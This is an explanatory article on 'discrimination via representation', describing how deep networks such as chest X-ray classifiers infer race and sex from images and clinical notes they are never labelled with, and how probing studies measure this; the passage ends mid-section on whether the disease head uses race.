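# Discrimination via representation: how deep networks encode race, sex and other protected attributes they are never given

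## How a network can learn an attribute it is never given

Discrimination via representation is a form of algorithmic discrimination in which a deep neural network treats people differently by race, sex, age or a similar characteristic that it was never given as an input. The network infers the characteristic from other data, such as an X-ray or a page of text, during its internal calculations. Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) named the category in *Fairness in Deep Learning*, a review of how such networks fail particular groups.

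A protected attribute is a characteristic on the basis of which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. In the United States, these attributes include race, sex, religion and disability. Leaving them out of the data does little to prevent discrimination by deep networks. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what a network computes.

### From an X-ray to a score

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) examines programs that detect disease in chest X-rays. The input to such a program is a grid of brightness values. The program's network is a stack of layers, each containing many small units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the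 unit's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025), a paper on repairing biased networks, explains that early layers typically respond to edges and textures and deeper ones to shapes and whole objects.

The list of activations at an intermediate layer is a representation of the image. In DenseNet-121, a standard design for this work, the second-to-last layer outputs 1,024 numbers. The final layer, or prediction head, multiplies them by its own weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a score between zero and one. Glocker's classifier computes 14 such scores from the same representation, one for each label in the data, including "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding".

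During training, the network processes labelled images, a loss function measures how far its scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The labels here concern disease. The patients' race and sex are in a separate table that the classifier never receives.

Researchers can recover protected attributes from a network that was never given them. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease, froze it, and then trained a small new classifier, called a probe, to predict race from its representation. The probe reached an AUC of 0.64. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUCs were higher for the diagnosis model in *From Detection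 to Mitigation* (2025): 0.77 for race, 0.82 for age and 0.93 for sex.

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, say that a model encodes group membership if one can infer the group from its representation with better than chance accuracy. These results fit that definition because its threshold is low enough that even 0.64 meets it.

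### Why deleting the column fails

The policy of leaving race or sex out of the data is called "fairness through unawareness", or sometimes "fairness through blindness". Objections to it predate the current generation of networks. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) included discrimination by "redundant encoding" in a catalogue of evils, and noted that such an encoding can cause harm even when nobody has recognised it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed unawareness as ineffective because of such encodings.

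The redundancy comes from proxies, which are input features or combinations of features that correlate with the protected attribute. Some are easy to identify. For example, a ZIP code or a surname can indicate race, and a careful analyst could delete these too. A proxy is harder to remove when it is a combination of features, none of which reveals much about the attribute on its own.

Suppose a population splits evenly into groups A and B, and a file holds 25 yes-or-no facts about each person. Each fact points to the right group 60% of the time: 60% of A answer yes, and 40% of B. Nobody would look twice at such a fact. Its correlation with group membership is only 0.2, and a guess based on it alone is wrong two times in five. Now let the facts be independent of one another within each group, and guess A whenever at least 13 of the 25 answers are yes. The guess is right if 13 or more cues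 point the right way, which has probability

P = Σ C(25, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 13, …, 25, ≈ 0.85.

Five cues would identify the group 68% of the time, and 101 cues about 98%. Deleting ten of the 25 cues does not help much, since the other 15 still identify the group 79% of the time. The network needs only a single unit to compute this vote, with equal weights on the 25 inputs and a suitable threshold.

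That sum assumes the 25 facts are independent. If they were all copies of one fact, the vote's accuracy would stay at 60%, and real cues lie somewhere between these two cases. The textbook chapter *Classification*, from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's book on fairness and machine learning, gives browsing history as a realistic example. A visit to one website correlates slightly with being female, and a long list of visits allows a fairly accurate guess. One has to measure how far the cues add up in a given dataset.

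Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, trained a classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the remaining inputs. To test what difference strong proxies make, they also changed positive training labels in the disadvantaged group to negative and trained models that never received the attribute. They then compared the groups' true positive rates, the share of real positives that the model labels positive, on uncorrupted test data. The gap in the table is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

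| Dataset and attribute | AUC for the attribute from other inputs | Gap, original labels | Gap, all positives in the disadvantaged group flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult (income), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

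When the other inputs identify the group, a model without the group column reproduces a prejudice in the labels almost as if it had the column. When they don't, the model can't associate the false labels as closely with one group. In Folktables, the advantaged group's true positive rate also falls, which is why the gap stays small. Datasets differ in many ways besides their proxies, so comparing them is suggestive at best. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed the most revealing features one at a time within Adult and within Folktables, and the effect of the corrupted labels shrank as the proxies weakened. Complete flipping is an extreme case, but flipping just a fifth of the labels raises the gap in Adult from 0.08 to 0.21.

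### Why training leaves the attribute in

So far this shows only that the inputs contain the information. There are three reasons to expect a network trained on something else to keep it, although a chest X-ray classifier, for example, could in principle discard everything except signs of disease.

In the simplest case, the protected attribute correlates with the label. In MIMIC-CXR, one of the two X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of White patients' scans are labelled with pleural effusion, compared with 16% of Black patients' scans. Black patients in both collections are also younger on average. Image features that correlate with race therefore help a little in predicting the label, so training reinforces them. *Classification* gives the example of a fictitious company that predicts income from the genome. DNA contains information about ancestry, and ancestry correlates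 with income in some countries, so the company unintentionally builds an ancestry detector. Such a feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid basis for the decision.

This reason applies even without shortcuts. Petersen and colleagues point out that when a disease is more common in one group, correct diagnoses carry information about the group. They simulated two groups with randomly chosen rates for each of several diseases, then guessed the group from the true labels alone, without images. The guesses became more accurate as the number of diseases grew, by the same arithmetic as with the 25 cues. Even a flawless classifier would therefore encode group membership, and removing that encoding would introduce errors.

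Correlation with the label cannot fully explain this, because networks also encode attributes that are almost unrelated to their task. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a network to classify faces as male or female. Race was nearly unrelated to that label in their data (0.035 on a scale from zero to one), yet an attack model inferred race from the representation with 62% accuracy, against 43% for always guessing the largest group. They then trained the network on faces of one race only, so that race could not correlate with the label, and the attack's accuracy on test faces of four races hardly changed. Their explanation is that a network trained on varied data learns general-purpose features, which are useful for many tasks besides its own. Consistent with this, the early layers of a sex classifier and a race classifier were very similar.

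Some of the information is present without any training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built artificial images with controlled shapes, textures and colours, and could decode all of these features above chance from the upper layers of networks with random weights. They could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Glocker's group had a comparable finding for chest X-rays, summarised by Sutariya and Petersen: networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. A disease classifier that encodes race may therefore not have learned to do so from the medical labels.

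Training does not necessarily remove information that the task does not need. The usual classification loss compares the label with the score and has no term for what else the representation encodes. Two networks with identical scores therefore have identical losses, even if one encodes race and the other does not. Hermann and Lampinen found that training partly suppressed irrelevant features, which became harder to decode than in the untrained network but remained decodable above chance.

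However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that, in a certain model of the data, a two-layer ReLU network learns background features that are uncorrelated with the label, even under weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Roughly, this happens because ReLU units are active for some examples and not others. Suppose the label is +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and a background feature has the same positive average μ in both groups. Each example for which a unit is active changes the unit's weight on that feature in proportion to the label times the feature's value. If the unit is active equally often for ill and healthy patients, the average changes of +μ and −μ cancel. But a ReLU unit that has begun to respond mainly to ill patients outputs zero for most healthy ones, so the positive changes go mostly uncancelled and the weight on the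 irrelevant feature grows. In a linear network every unit is always active, so the effect disappears.

The theorem covers a two-layer network and features that do not overlap, a much simpler setting than a DenseNet trained on chest X-rays, and a background feature in the proof is far simpler than race. It does show that we can't presume training filters out useless features. Balancing the data so that the attribute no longer predicts the label may not stop a network from learning the attribute either. Du and colleagues cite studies in which networks captured gender or race from balanced data, and conclude that the training itself has to change, for instance by adding a penalty when the attribute can be predicted from the representation.

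### Measures of unequal outcomes

Researchers mostly judge whether a network treats groups unfairly by comparing statistics of its decisions. Three comparisons recur in the literature.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced, requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, which is the share of real negatives that the classifier labels positive. Calibration by group requires scores to match actual rates in every group. For example, among patients with a score of 0.3, 30% of each group should have the disease.

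These requirements conflict when prevalence, the share of a group that truly has the condition, differs between groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate of pleural effusion is 27% among White patients and 16% among Black patients. A classifier that flagged 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups would satisfy equalized odds. Per thousand patients, it would flag 216 ill and 73 healthy in the White group, and 128 ill and 84 healthy in the Black group. It would fail demographic parity, because it would flag 29% of White patients and 21% of Black patients. Three quarters of the flagged White patients would be ill, compared with three fifths of the flagged Black patients. The chapter *Classification* proves that if prevalence differs and a classifier makes any false positive errors, the groups cannot have both equal error rates and an equal share of positive decisions that are correct.

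A finding of "no disparity" depends a good deal on the measure. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 299 models and two hospitals, no model had a significant race difference in AUC at either hospital, but the race difference in false positive rate was significant for 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can be the same for two groups even when one group's scores are generally higher. Applying a shared threshold to those scores can then produce different false positive rates.

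All of these are facts about the joint pattern of groups, outcomes and decisions, and they don't show what mechanism produced it. A gap may come from a network that relies on race, or from a difference between the patient groups that any accurate classifier would reflect.

### The taxonomy and its leading example

Du and colleagues do try to sort unfairness by mechanism. They divide it first into discriminatory outcomes and unequal quality, and then split the outcomes in two:

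- Discrimination via input has a source that one can find among the input features. A loan system marks down applicants from certain ZIP codes and thereby disadvantages certain races.
- Discrimination via representation has no such identifiable source. With an image, hardly any pixel or region can take the blame, and an investigator has to look at the intermediate layers.
- Prediction quality disparity means that the system simply works less well for some people. In one audit of three commercial face classifiers, error rates ran up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

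Input and representation are less distinct than they appear in the list. A deep network that infers race from ZIP codes and surnames also encodes race in its intermediate layers. The categories differ mainly in where an investigator can hope to find the problem, which depends on the data and the available tools as much as on the network.

The leading example of discrimination via representation is a network that identifies a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists cannot do. The networks behind this result had the task of predicting sex, among other things, and no decision depended on the prediction, so nobody could have been treated worse because of it. Du's table lists the example with the claim that the network "shows discrimination based on gender", but the result shows only that the retina contains information about sex and that a network can extract it.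 Openja and colleagues repeated the example under the same heading in 2025. The table's other example is a credit-scoring network that encodes the demographics of the people whose texts it processes. As described there, it does not show that anyone was treated worse either.

Elsewhere, the review clearly distinguishes between encoding a protected attribute and using it. Du and colleagues recommend testing first whether the representation has captured the attribute, then how much the attribute contributes to the prediction. Their example is a classifier for pictures of doctors. Pushing the network's activations in a "not-woman" direction (a concept activation vector) raised its confidence that the picture showed a doctor, which is evidence about the network's decision and not just its representation.

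### Encoded, used, harmful

The literature does not always distinguish between three claims about an attribute. An attribute is encoded if a probe can recover it from the representation better than chance. It is used if it causally affects the decision, so that changing only the encoded attribute would change the output. The use is harmful if it wrongs someone.

A toy example shows how a classifier can encode race without using it. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, z₁ for cloudiness at the base of the lung and z₂ for a texture that differs between racial groups but not between the ill and the healthy. The head computes the score as 1·z₁ + 0·z₂. A probe can recover race from z₂, perhaps perfectly, but z₂ has no effect on the score. If the second weight were 0.5, the head would use the attribute, and the probe's accuracy would be the same. Glocker and colleagues make this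 point with colours and shapes. Features that suffice to classify colour may also suffice to classify shape, under different weights, although shape is irrelevant to colour. Recovering an attribute is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a head uses it. In a real network, one cannot tell whether the head uses race by reading its weights, because the representation's 1,024 numbers are unlabelled and race may be spread over all of them.

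A network that uses a protected attribute does not necessarily harm anyone. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so a risk score that used sex neither directly nor indirectly would be worse for everybody. According to *Classification*, ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated for each group, but only if the classifier can detect group membership. Whether a particular use wrongs someone depends on whether the correlation behind it is real or an artefact of biased labels, whether it holds at other hospitals, and who is harmed by the errors.

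A network can also treat groups unequally when its representation does not encode group membership. Suppose ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease than ill patients in the other. A network whose representation must have the same distribution in both groups has to place a severe case from one group where it places a milder case from the other, and the two then receive the same risk score. Petersen and colleagues observe that the network can do this only by handling similar patients differently according to their group, which the requirement was supposed to prevent.

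## Networks trained to predict race or sex from medical data

The most direct way to test whether medical data contain a protected attribute is to train a network to predict it. The labels are the patients' sex or race instead of their diseases, so learning any pattern that separates the groups lowers the loss. If the network predicts the attribute well for patients outside its training set, the data contain information about it.

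The retinal photographs that Du and colleagues used as their leading example come from a study of this kind, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017). Doctors estimate the risk of heart disease from a patient's age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and blood tests, but some of these are often missing from the file. The team, at Google, wanted to know how many of these factors they could predict from a cheap photograph of the eye. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, most from an American screening service for diabetic eye disease and the rest from UK Biobank, a British research cohort. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on new patients from either source.

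The networks also inferred ethnicity, with a kappa of 0.60 in the British data and 0.75 in the American data. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, since 90% of the British patients were White and a network could reach that accuracy by always predicting "White".

To find where in the eye the information lies, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that also output a map of the regions with the most weight in each prediction. Ophthalmologists reviewed 100 images per prediction without knowing which prediction they were looking at. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The maps give a rough location but don't identify a feature that a doctor could look for, and they come from weaker networks than the ones that reached 0.97.

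### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

Male and female bodies differ in many known ways, so an unknown difference in the eye is fairly easy to accept. Race is more puzzling, because radiologists know of no sign of it in a chest X-ray. Yet *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) had reported that programs given only the X-ray called ill patients healthy more often in some racial groups than in others. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks could recognise race directly.

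The chest X-rays came from three large collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (53,073 patients), CheXpert from Stanford (65,400) and a private one from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518). The networks had to classify patients as Asian, Black or White, and the labels were the races that patients had reported to the hospital. The study excluded groups with too few patients to analyse, such as Native Americans, and also Hispanic patients, because the hospitals recorded that category in different ways.

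Within each collection, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for every group. When a network trained on one collection classified patients from another, the AUC was at least 0.91. For chest CT, the AUC was 0.96 on patients from the same trial as the training data, and 0.87 and 0.90 on patients from two other hospitals. It was about 0.9 on hand X-rays and on neck X-rays, and 0.81 on mammograms. A race classifier in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024) reached a higher AUC on mammograms, 0.95.

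Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks were only detecting differences between Black and White patients in build, bone density or the diseases that bring them to hospital. They trained classifiers on the suspected factors without the images, and trained image networks on X-rays in which they had dimmed the brightest pixels to hide bone.

| What the classifier received | Collection | AUC for race |
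|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, Emory | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.52–0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Emory | 0.64–0.65 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest pixels dimmed | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert | 0.94–0.96 |

They also held the factors fixed. Among patients in the same band of body-mass index, the AUC from the image was still 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients whose X-rays were labelled "no finding" it was 0.91 to 0.95.

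The low numbers in the table are weaker evidence against proxies than they look. Body-mass index leaves out the shape of the ribcage and where the fat lies, and a yes-or-no disease label leaves out how far the disease has gone. An X-ray shows all of this, so a classifier that does badly with the crude records might do much better with the detail. The abstract states that detection "is not due to proxies", but the discussion says that these features in combination with others could be partly responsible, which is closer to what the tests support. When the team trained a network on a version of MIMIC-CXR with equal disease rates across groups, the AUC for Black patients was only 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. Balancing usually means discarding patients, so a smaller training set may be the reason, but the main text does not discuss it.

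In another set of experiments, the team degraded the images. Networks trained on low-pass filtered images, which keep broad shapes but lose fine detail, did well until the blur was severe. Networks trained on high-pass filtered images, which keep fine detail but lose broad shapes, did well long after every recognisable structhad gone and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions down to 160 by 160 pixels and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Noise and blur did more harm when the team added them only to the test images and kept the original network. The AUC was then 0.74 to 0.80 with noise and 0.64 to 0.72 with blur.

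The signal is also spread across the image. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares. Blanking any one square left the AUC for distinguishing White patients from the others at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on one square alone gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 in the top row, about 0.81 in the middle row and as little as 0.60 in the bottom row. The cues are therefore highly redundant, as in the example of the 25 yes-or-no facts, and covering one part of a chest X-ray does not remove the information about race.

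An earlier paper, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), reported a much lower AUC for race, 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). Sample size is a simpler explanation than the training procedure, which Gichoya and colleagues suggest was at fault because Jabbour's network was first trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, then adjusted to a third hospital's patients. Their explanation isn't very convincing, since the same procedure gave an AUC of 0.96 for sex in the same patients. Jabbour and colleagues had 1,296 patients, of whom 9% were Black. After setting aside patients for validation and testing, they had roughly 75 Black patients to train on, compared with more than 5,000 in Gichoya's MIMIC-CXR training set. Age alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.61 in those 1,296 patients, so the network may have learned little about race beyond signs of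 age.

### Which signals carry race

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, went further than the low-resolution result by removing all spatial information. For each of nearly 300,000 X-rays, they calculated the share of pixels at each shade of grey and gave a classifier only those shares, so shuffling an X-ray's pixels would not change its prediction. The classifier distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

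The shades of grey in an image depend on both the patient's body and the machine. To separate the two, Burns and colleagues restricted one analysis to a single scanner model, a fixed tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. Networks trained on the full images reached 0.99 with or without these restrictions. Counts of the pixels at each shade still gave 0.69 on their own for Black against White patients when the team also limited the data to male inpatients aged 60 to 80. The team acknowledges that these counts still partly reflect body build.

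Other work gives the recording process a larger role. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Lotter (2024) found that technical parameters such as the view position are major contributors to race detection. The X-ray beam usually enters from behind for patients who can stand and from the front for patients in bed. If a hospital takes bedside X-rays of one group more often, the view carries some information about race. Lotter also reports, in the article's title, that mitigating these factors "reduces underdiagnosis bias". If so, part of the apparent response to a patient's race is a response to how the hospital took the picture, which is much easier to correct.

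Burns's results are compatible with Lotter's. A network that reaches an AUC of 0.99 without differences in scanner and exposure may still use those differences when they are present, because redundant cues can substitute for one another. For the same reason, removing a cue and checking whether the AUC drops cannot show how much that cue contributes in ordinary use.

The most sceptical account of race prediction comes from a study of heart ultrasound, *Deep Learning Discovery of Demographic Biomarkers in Echocardiography* (2022). Duffy, Clarke and colleagues trained networks on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested them at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but their AUC for race was only 0.63 (White patients) to 0.71 (Black patients). Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai did worse on race, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60.

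Duffy and colleagues suspected confounders, meaning characteristics visible in the image that happen to be more common in one racial group. They tested this with sex, varying the share of men among White and non-White patients in training sets of equal size. When the sexes were balanced, the AUC for distinguishing White from non-White patients was 0.57. It rose to 0.84 as the skew grew towards a set in which every White patient was male and every non-White patient female. That AUC was about the level of a network trained to predict sex, and the network trained to predict race had become a sex classifier. Skewing race in the training data for a sex classifier made almost no difference.

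A simple statistical model given only age, sex and diagnoses such as hypertension and kidney disease predicted race with an AUC of 0.62. The networks using videos did no better at the same hospital. Duffy and colleagues conclude that their networks predicted race mostly through confounders, and titled the published version of the article *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*.

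Duffy's experiment shows that a confounder can produce a high AUC for race, but it is unclear whether confounding explains the X-ray results. In the ultrasound data, diagnoses predict race as well as the images do, so they can account for the images' full performance. In Gichoya's X-ray data, a comparable list of recorded confounders reaches an AUC of only 0.65, while the images exceed 0.95. Unrecorded confounders might account for the difference.

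Some of the racial cues may lie in the tissue around the organ. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) describes networks that predicted race very accurately from single MRI images of the heart. The networks responded most strongly to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, but was lower when they cropped the images tightly around it. Similarly, Gichoya's networks recognised race better from the parts of a chest X-ray outside the lungs than from the lungs. An ultrasound video of the heart shows little of the surrounding body, which might be why Duffy's networks had so much less information about race to use. This is only a conjecture, because no single study compares the three kinds of image in the same patients. In 2026, Sutariya and Petersen still described the racial cues in chest X-rays as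 diffuse.

### Race in the wording of clinical notes

When the data are text, people can read the cues. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, collected nursing notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals, in Boston and New York. They deleted explicit terms such as "African-American" and "Caucasian", and also removed area codes and neighbourhoods from the New York notes. The best classifier still predicted race with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. It combined two methods that are simpler than a deep network and use only which words appear in the notes. The language model the team tried on the Boston notes did worse.

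Some of the predictive words were about illness, with "sickle", "asthma" and the abbreviation for hypertension pointing to Black patients. Others were about religion and origin and, a little surprisingly, survived the redaction. In New York, "Baptist" pointed to Black patients, while "kosher" and "Russian" pointed to White ones. When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each group from the Boston notes, the AUC fell to 0.73, so a good deal of the signal comes from the remaining words.

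The more troubling words carry information about the staff. "Pale", "reddened" and terms for bruising were among the strongest predictors that a patient was White, although nurses ought to record these symptoms in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses may miss them on darker skin. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. In Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. A program that learns from such notes receives information about how the hospital treated and described patients as well as about their conditions, and filtering out racial terms would not remove it.

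### What "humans cannot see it" rests on

Much of the concern about these results arises because people cannot match them. Some argue that if a diagnostic program relied on race, a radiologist checking its work against the same X-ray could not tell.

The claim that radiologists cannot identify race from X-rays is mostly an assumption. Gichoya and colleagues cite a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible, but they report no test in which radiologists tried. The preprint called the task "not possible for human experts", and Adam and colleagues later cited it as a finding that expert radiologists were "completely unable" to do it. The published article says only that experts often cannot. The retinal study also lacks such a test, since its ophthalmologists judged maps and not the sex of patients.

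Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten redacted notes each, five about Black patients and five about White patients. The physicians identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. These results can't be compared fairly with the classifier's. The team had picked four notes that the model classified correctly, four that it classified wrongly and two on which it was undecided, so the model also performed at chance on these ten notes. The physicians also judged single notes, whereas the best classifier had pooled every note from a patient's stay.

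It is still plausible that radiologists cannot see race in a chest X-ray, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the networks' AUCs. Radiologists have had no reason to learn the task and, unlike the networks, have not been trained on thousands of labelled examples. Their untrained ability is what matters for oversight, because the doctors who would supervise a diagnostic program are untrained in this task too.

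### What a race label measures

Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that combines how others see a person with how the person identifies. They note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. They prefer self-reported race to genetic ancestry because discrimination depends on social identity, and doctors who make biased decisions have almost never seen the patient's genome.

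In practice, the race label is an entry in an American hospital's records, and it is unknown for 28% of CheXpert patients. Some networks trained in Boston also work in Atlanta, which shows that their cues hold across American hospitals, but the result may not extend to a country that defines racial categories differently.

A social category can still have physical correlates. Poverty and poor access to care affect which diseases people have and how advanced they are. Some inherited features vary with ancestry, which overlaps with race, and hospitals may handle groups differently. Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks were detecting the accumulated effects of disadvantage on the body. If so, race should be easier to recognise in older patients, but the AUC hardly varied with age. This counts against a gradual build-up as the main cue, though not against social causes that act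 early in life.

Duffy and colleagues worry that readers will take such results as proof that races are biologically distinct. Their own experiment illustrates why that inference fails, since a network that was detecting sex achieved a high AUC for "White". An AUC of 0.98 shows that something in the images is associated with the label in the records, but not what that something is or how the two came to be connected.

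### Why a race classifier is not a diagnostic model

Training on race reinforces every cue that separates the groups, whereas training on disease reinforces only some of them. A race classifier therefore indicates how much a diagnostic network could pick up about race, which may be far more than it does pick up. On MIMIC-CXR, networks trained on race reached about 0.98, compared with 0.64 for the probe by Sutariya and Petersen, although the two teams chose and balanced their patients differently.

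Gichoya and colleagues overstep this limit at the end of their article, where they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". Their evidence is that some networks can recognise race and that other networks, in earlier studies, made unequal errors. This does not show that the networks in the earlier studies made those errors by recognising race, and the researchers acknowledge in the same discussion that they established no new disparities.

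Two of the teams did test what happens when an attribute helps a network predict the labels, using training data arranged for that purpose. Jabbour and colleagues trained a network to detect heart failure on a set of patients in which all patients of one sex had heart failure and none of the other did, a more extreme skew than in any hospital's records. On test patients for whom sex and heart failure were unrelated, its AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained without the skew.

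Adam and colleagues simulated a milder bias using the notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients. They randomly assigned half of each group an imaginary condition and made up treatment decisions that favoured White patients with the condition. They then trained a simple classifier to recommend the treatment from the redacted notes and the condition. When the made-up decisions gave Black patients the treatment 10 percentage points less often, the classifier recommended it for them about 3 points less often. A 30-point bias produced a gap of nearly 10 points. The classifier reproduced only about a third of the bias, which Adam and colleagues attributed to the notes being an imperfect guide to race.

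## Probing networks that were trained for another task

Researchers find out how much a diagnostic network has learned about race by training a probe on the finished network's representation.

### The procedure

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) did this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the journal version of their 2021 preprint. Their experiment had five steps:

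1. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 76,205 X-rays from CheXpert to predict the 14 disease labels.
2. They froze the network's weights and removed its prediction head.
3. They attached a new head and trained it on the patients' recorded race. From the 1,024 numbers of the representation z, the new head gives each racial group g the score w_g · z + b_g. With three groups (Asian, Black and White) there are 3,075 adjustable numbers, and training changes nothing else.
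4. They tested this probe on 38,240 X-rays of patients who were not in the training data.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 with other networks, including two that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues had already run a similar test and concluded from its success that disease models were at risk of relying on race. The fifth step makes that conclusion much harder to justify. Each figure below is the AUC for telling one group from the other two.

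| Network behind the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race about as well from the disease network trained only on White patients and from the ImageNet network as from the disease network trained on all patients. Race could not have correlated with disease in the White-only training data, and the ImageNet network had never processed a medical image. For sex, the probe's AUC was above 0.90 on a disease network trained on all patients, on one trained only on men and on the ImageNet network.

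The result in the fourth row is plausible because random weights still turn different images into different numbers, and the probe can learn a useful combination of 1,024 random mixtures of the pixels. Burns and colleagues found that the shades of grey alone carry some information about race, and a random network may well preserve something that simple.

All four networks encode race by the definition used so far. But a probe's AUC depends on the images and the network's architecture as well as on what the network learned. Disease training contributes the difference in AUC between the first and third rows, about 0.01.

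### Colours and shapes

Even a large difference would not show that the prediction head uses race. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with crosses and circles, some blue and some orange. Each object has two features, x₁ and x₂, and the main task is to classify colour. A probe then tests for shape. The two tasks can be related in three ways.

With separate features, colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂. A network trained on colour needs to keep only x₁, and a probe for shape then fails.

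With shared features, both tasks need both numbers but combine them differently. Suppose the objects lie at these points:

| Object | x₁ | x₂ | Colour score, x₁ + x₂ | Shape score, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Orange cross | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Orange circle | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The head gets every colour right by adding the two numbers, and a probe that subtracts them gets every shape right. But turning a blue cross into a blue circle leaves the colour score at 1, so the head doesn't use shape.

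Two tasks are correlated if, for example, nearly all the blue objects are crosses and nearly all the orange ones are circles. One boundary can then separate both the colours and the shapes, so a classifier trained on colour may be relying on shape.

A failed probe suggests that the two tasks use separate features, but a successful one could result from shared features or from correlated tasks. The probe's accuracy does not help distinguish these explanations, since the probe for shape is already perfect in the table. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

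A disease classifier may be safe to use if it encodes race through shared features, but there is more reason to worry if race and disease are correlated tasks. The researchers therefore looked for further evidence of which was true of their own classifier.

### Does the disease head use race?

They first trained a multitask network, with one representation and three heads, for disease, sex and race. It diagnosed disease about as well as a network trained on disease alone, whereas explicit training on race might be expected to improve the diagnoses if race helped to predict disease. On CheXpert, the multitask network's AUC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the disease-only network. On MIMIC-CXR, the two networks had the same AUCs.

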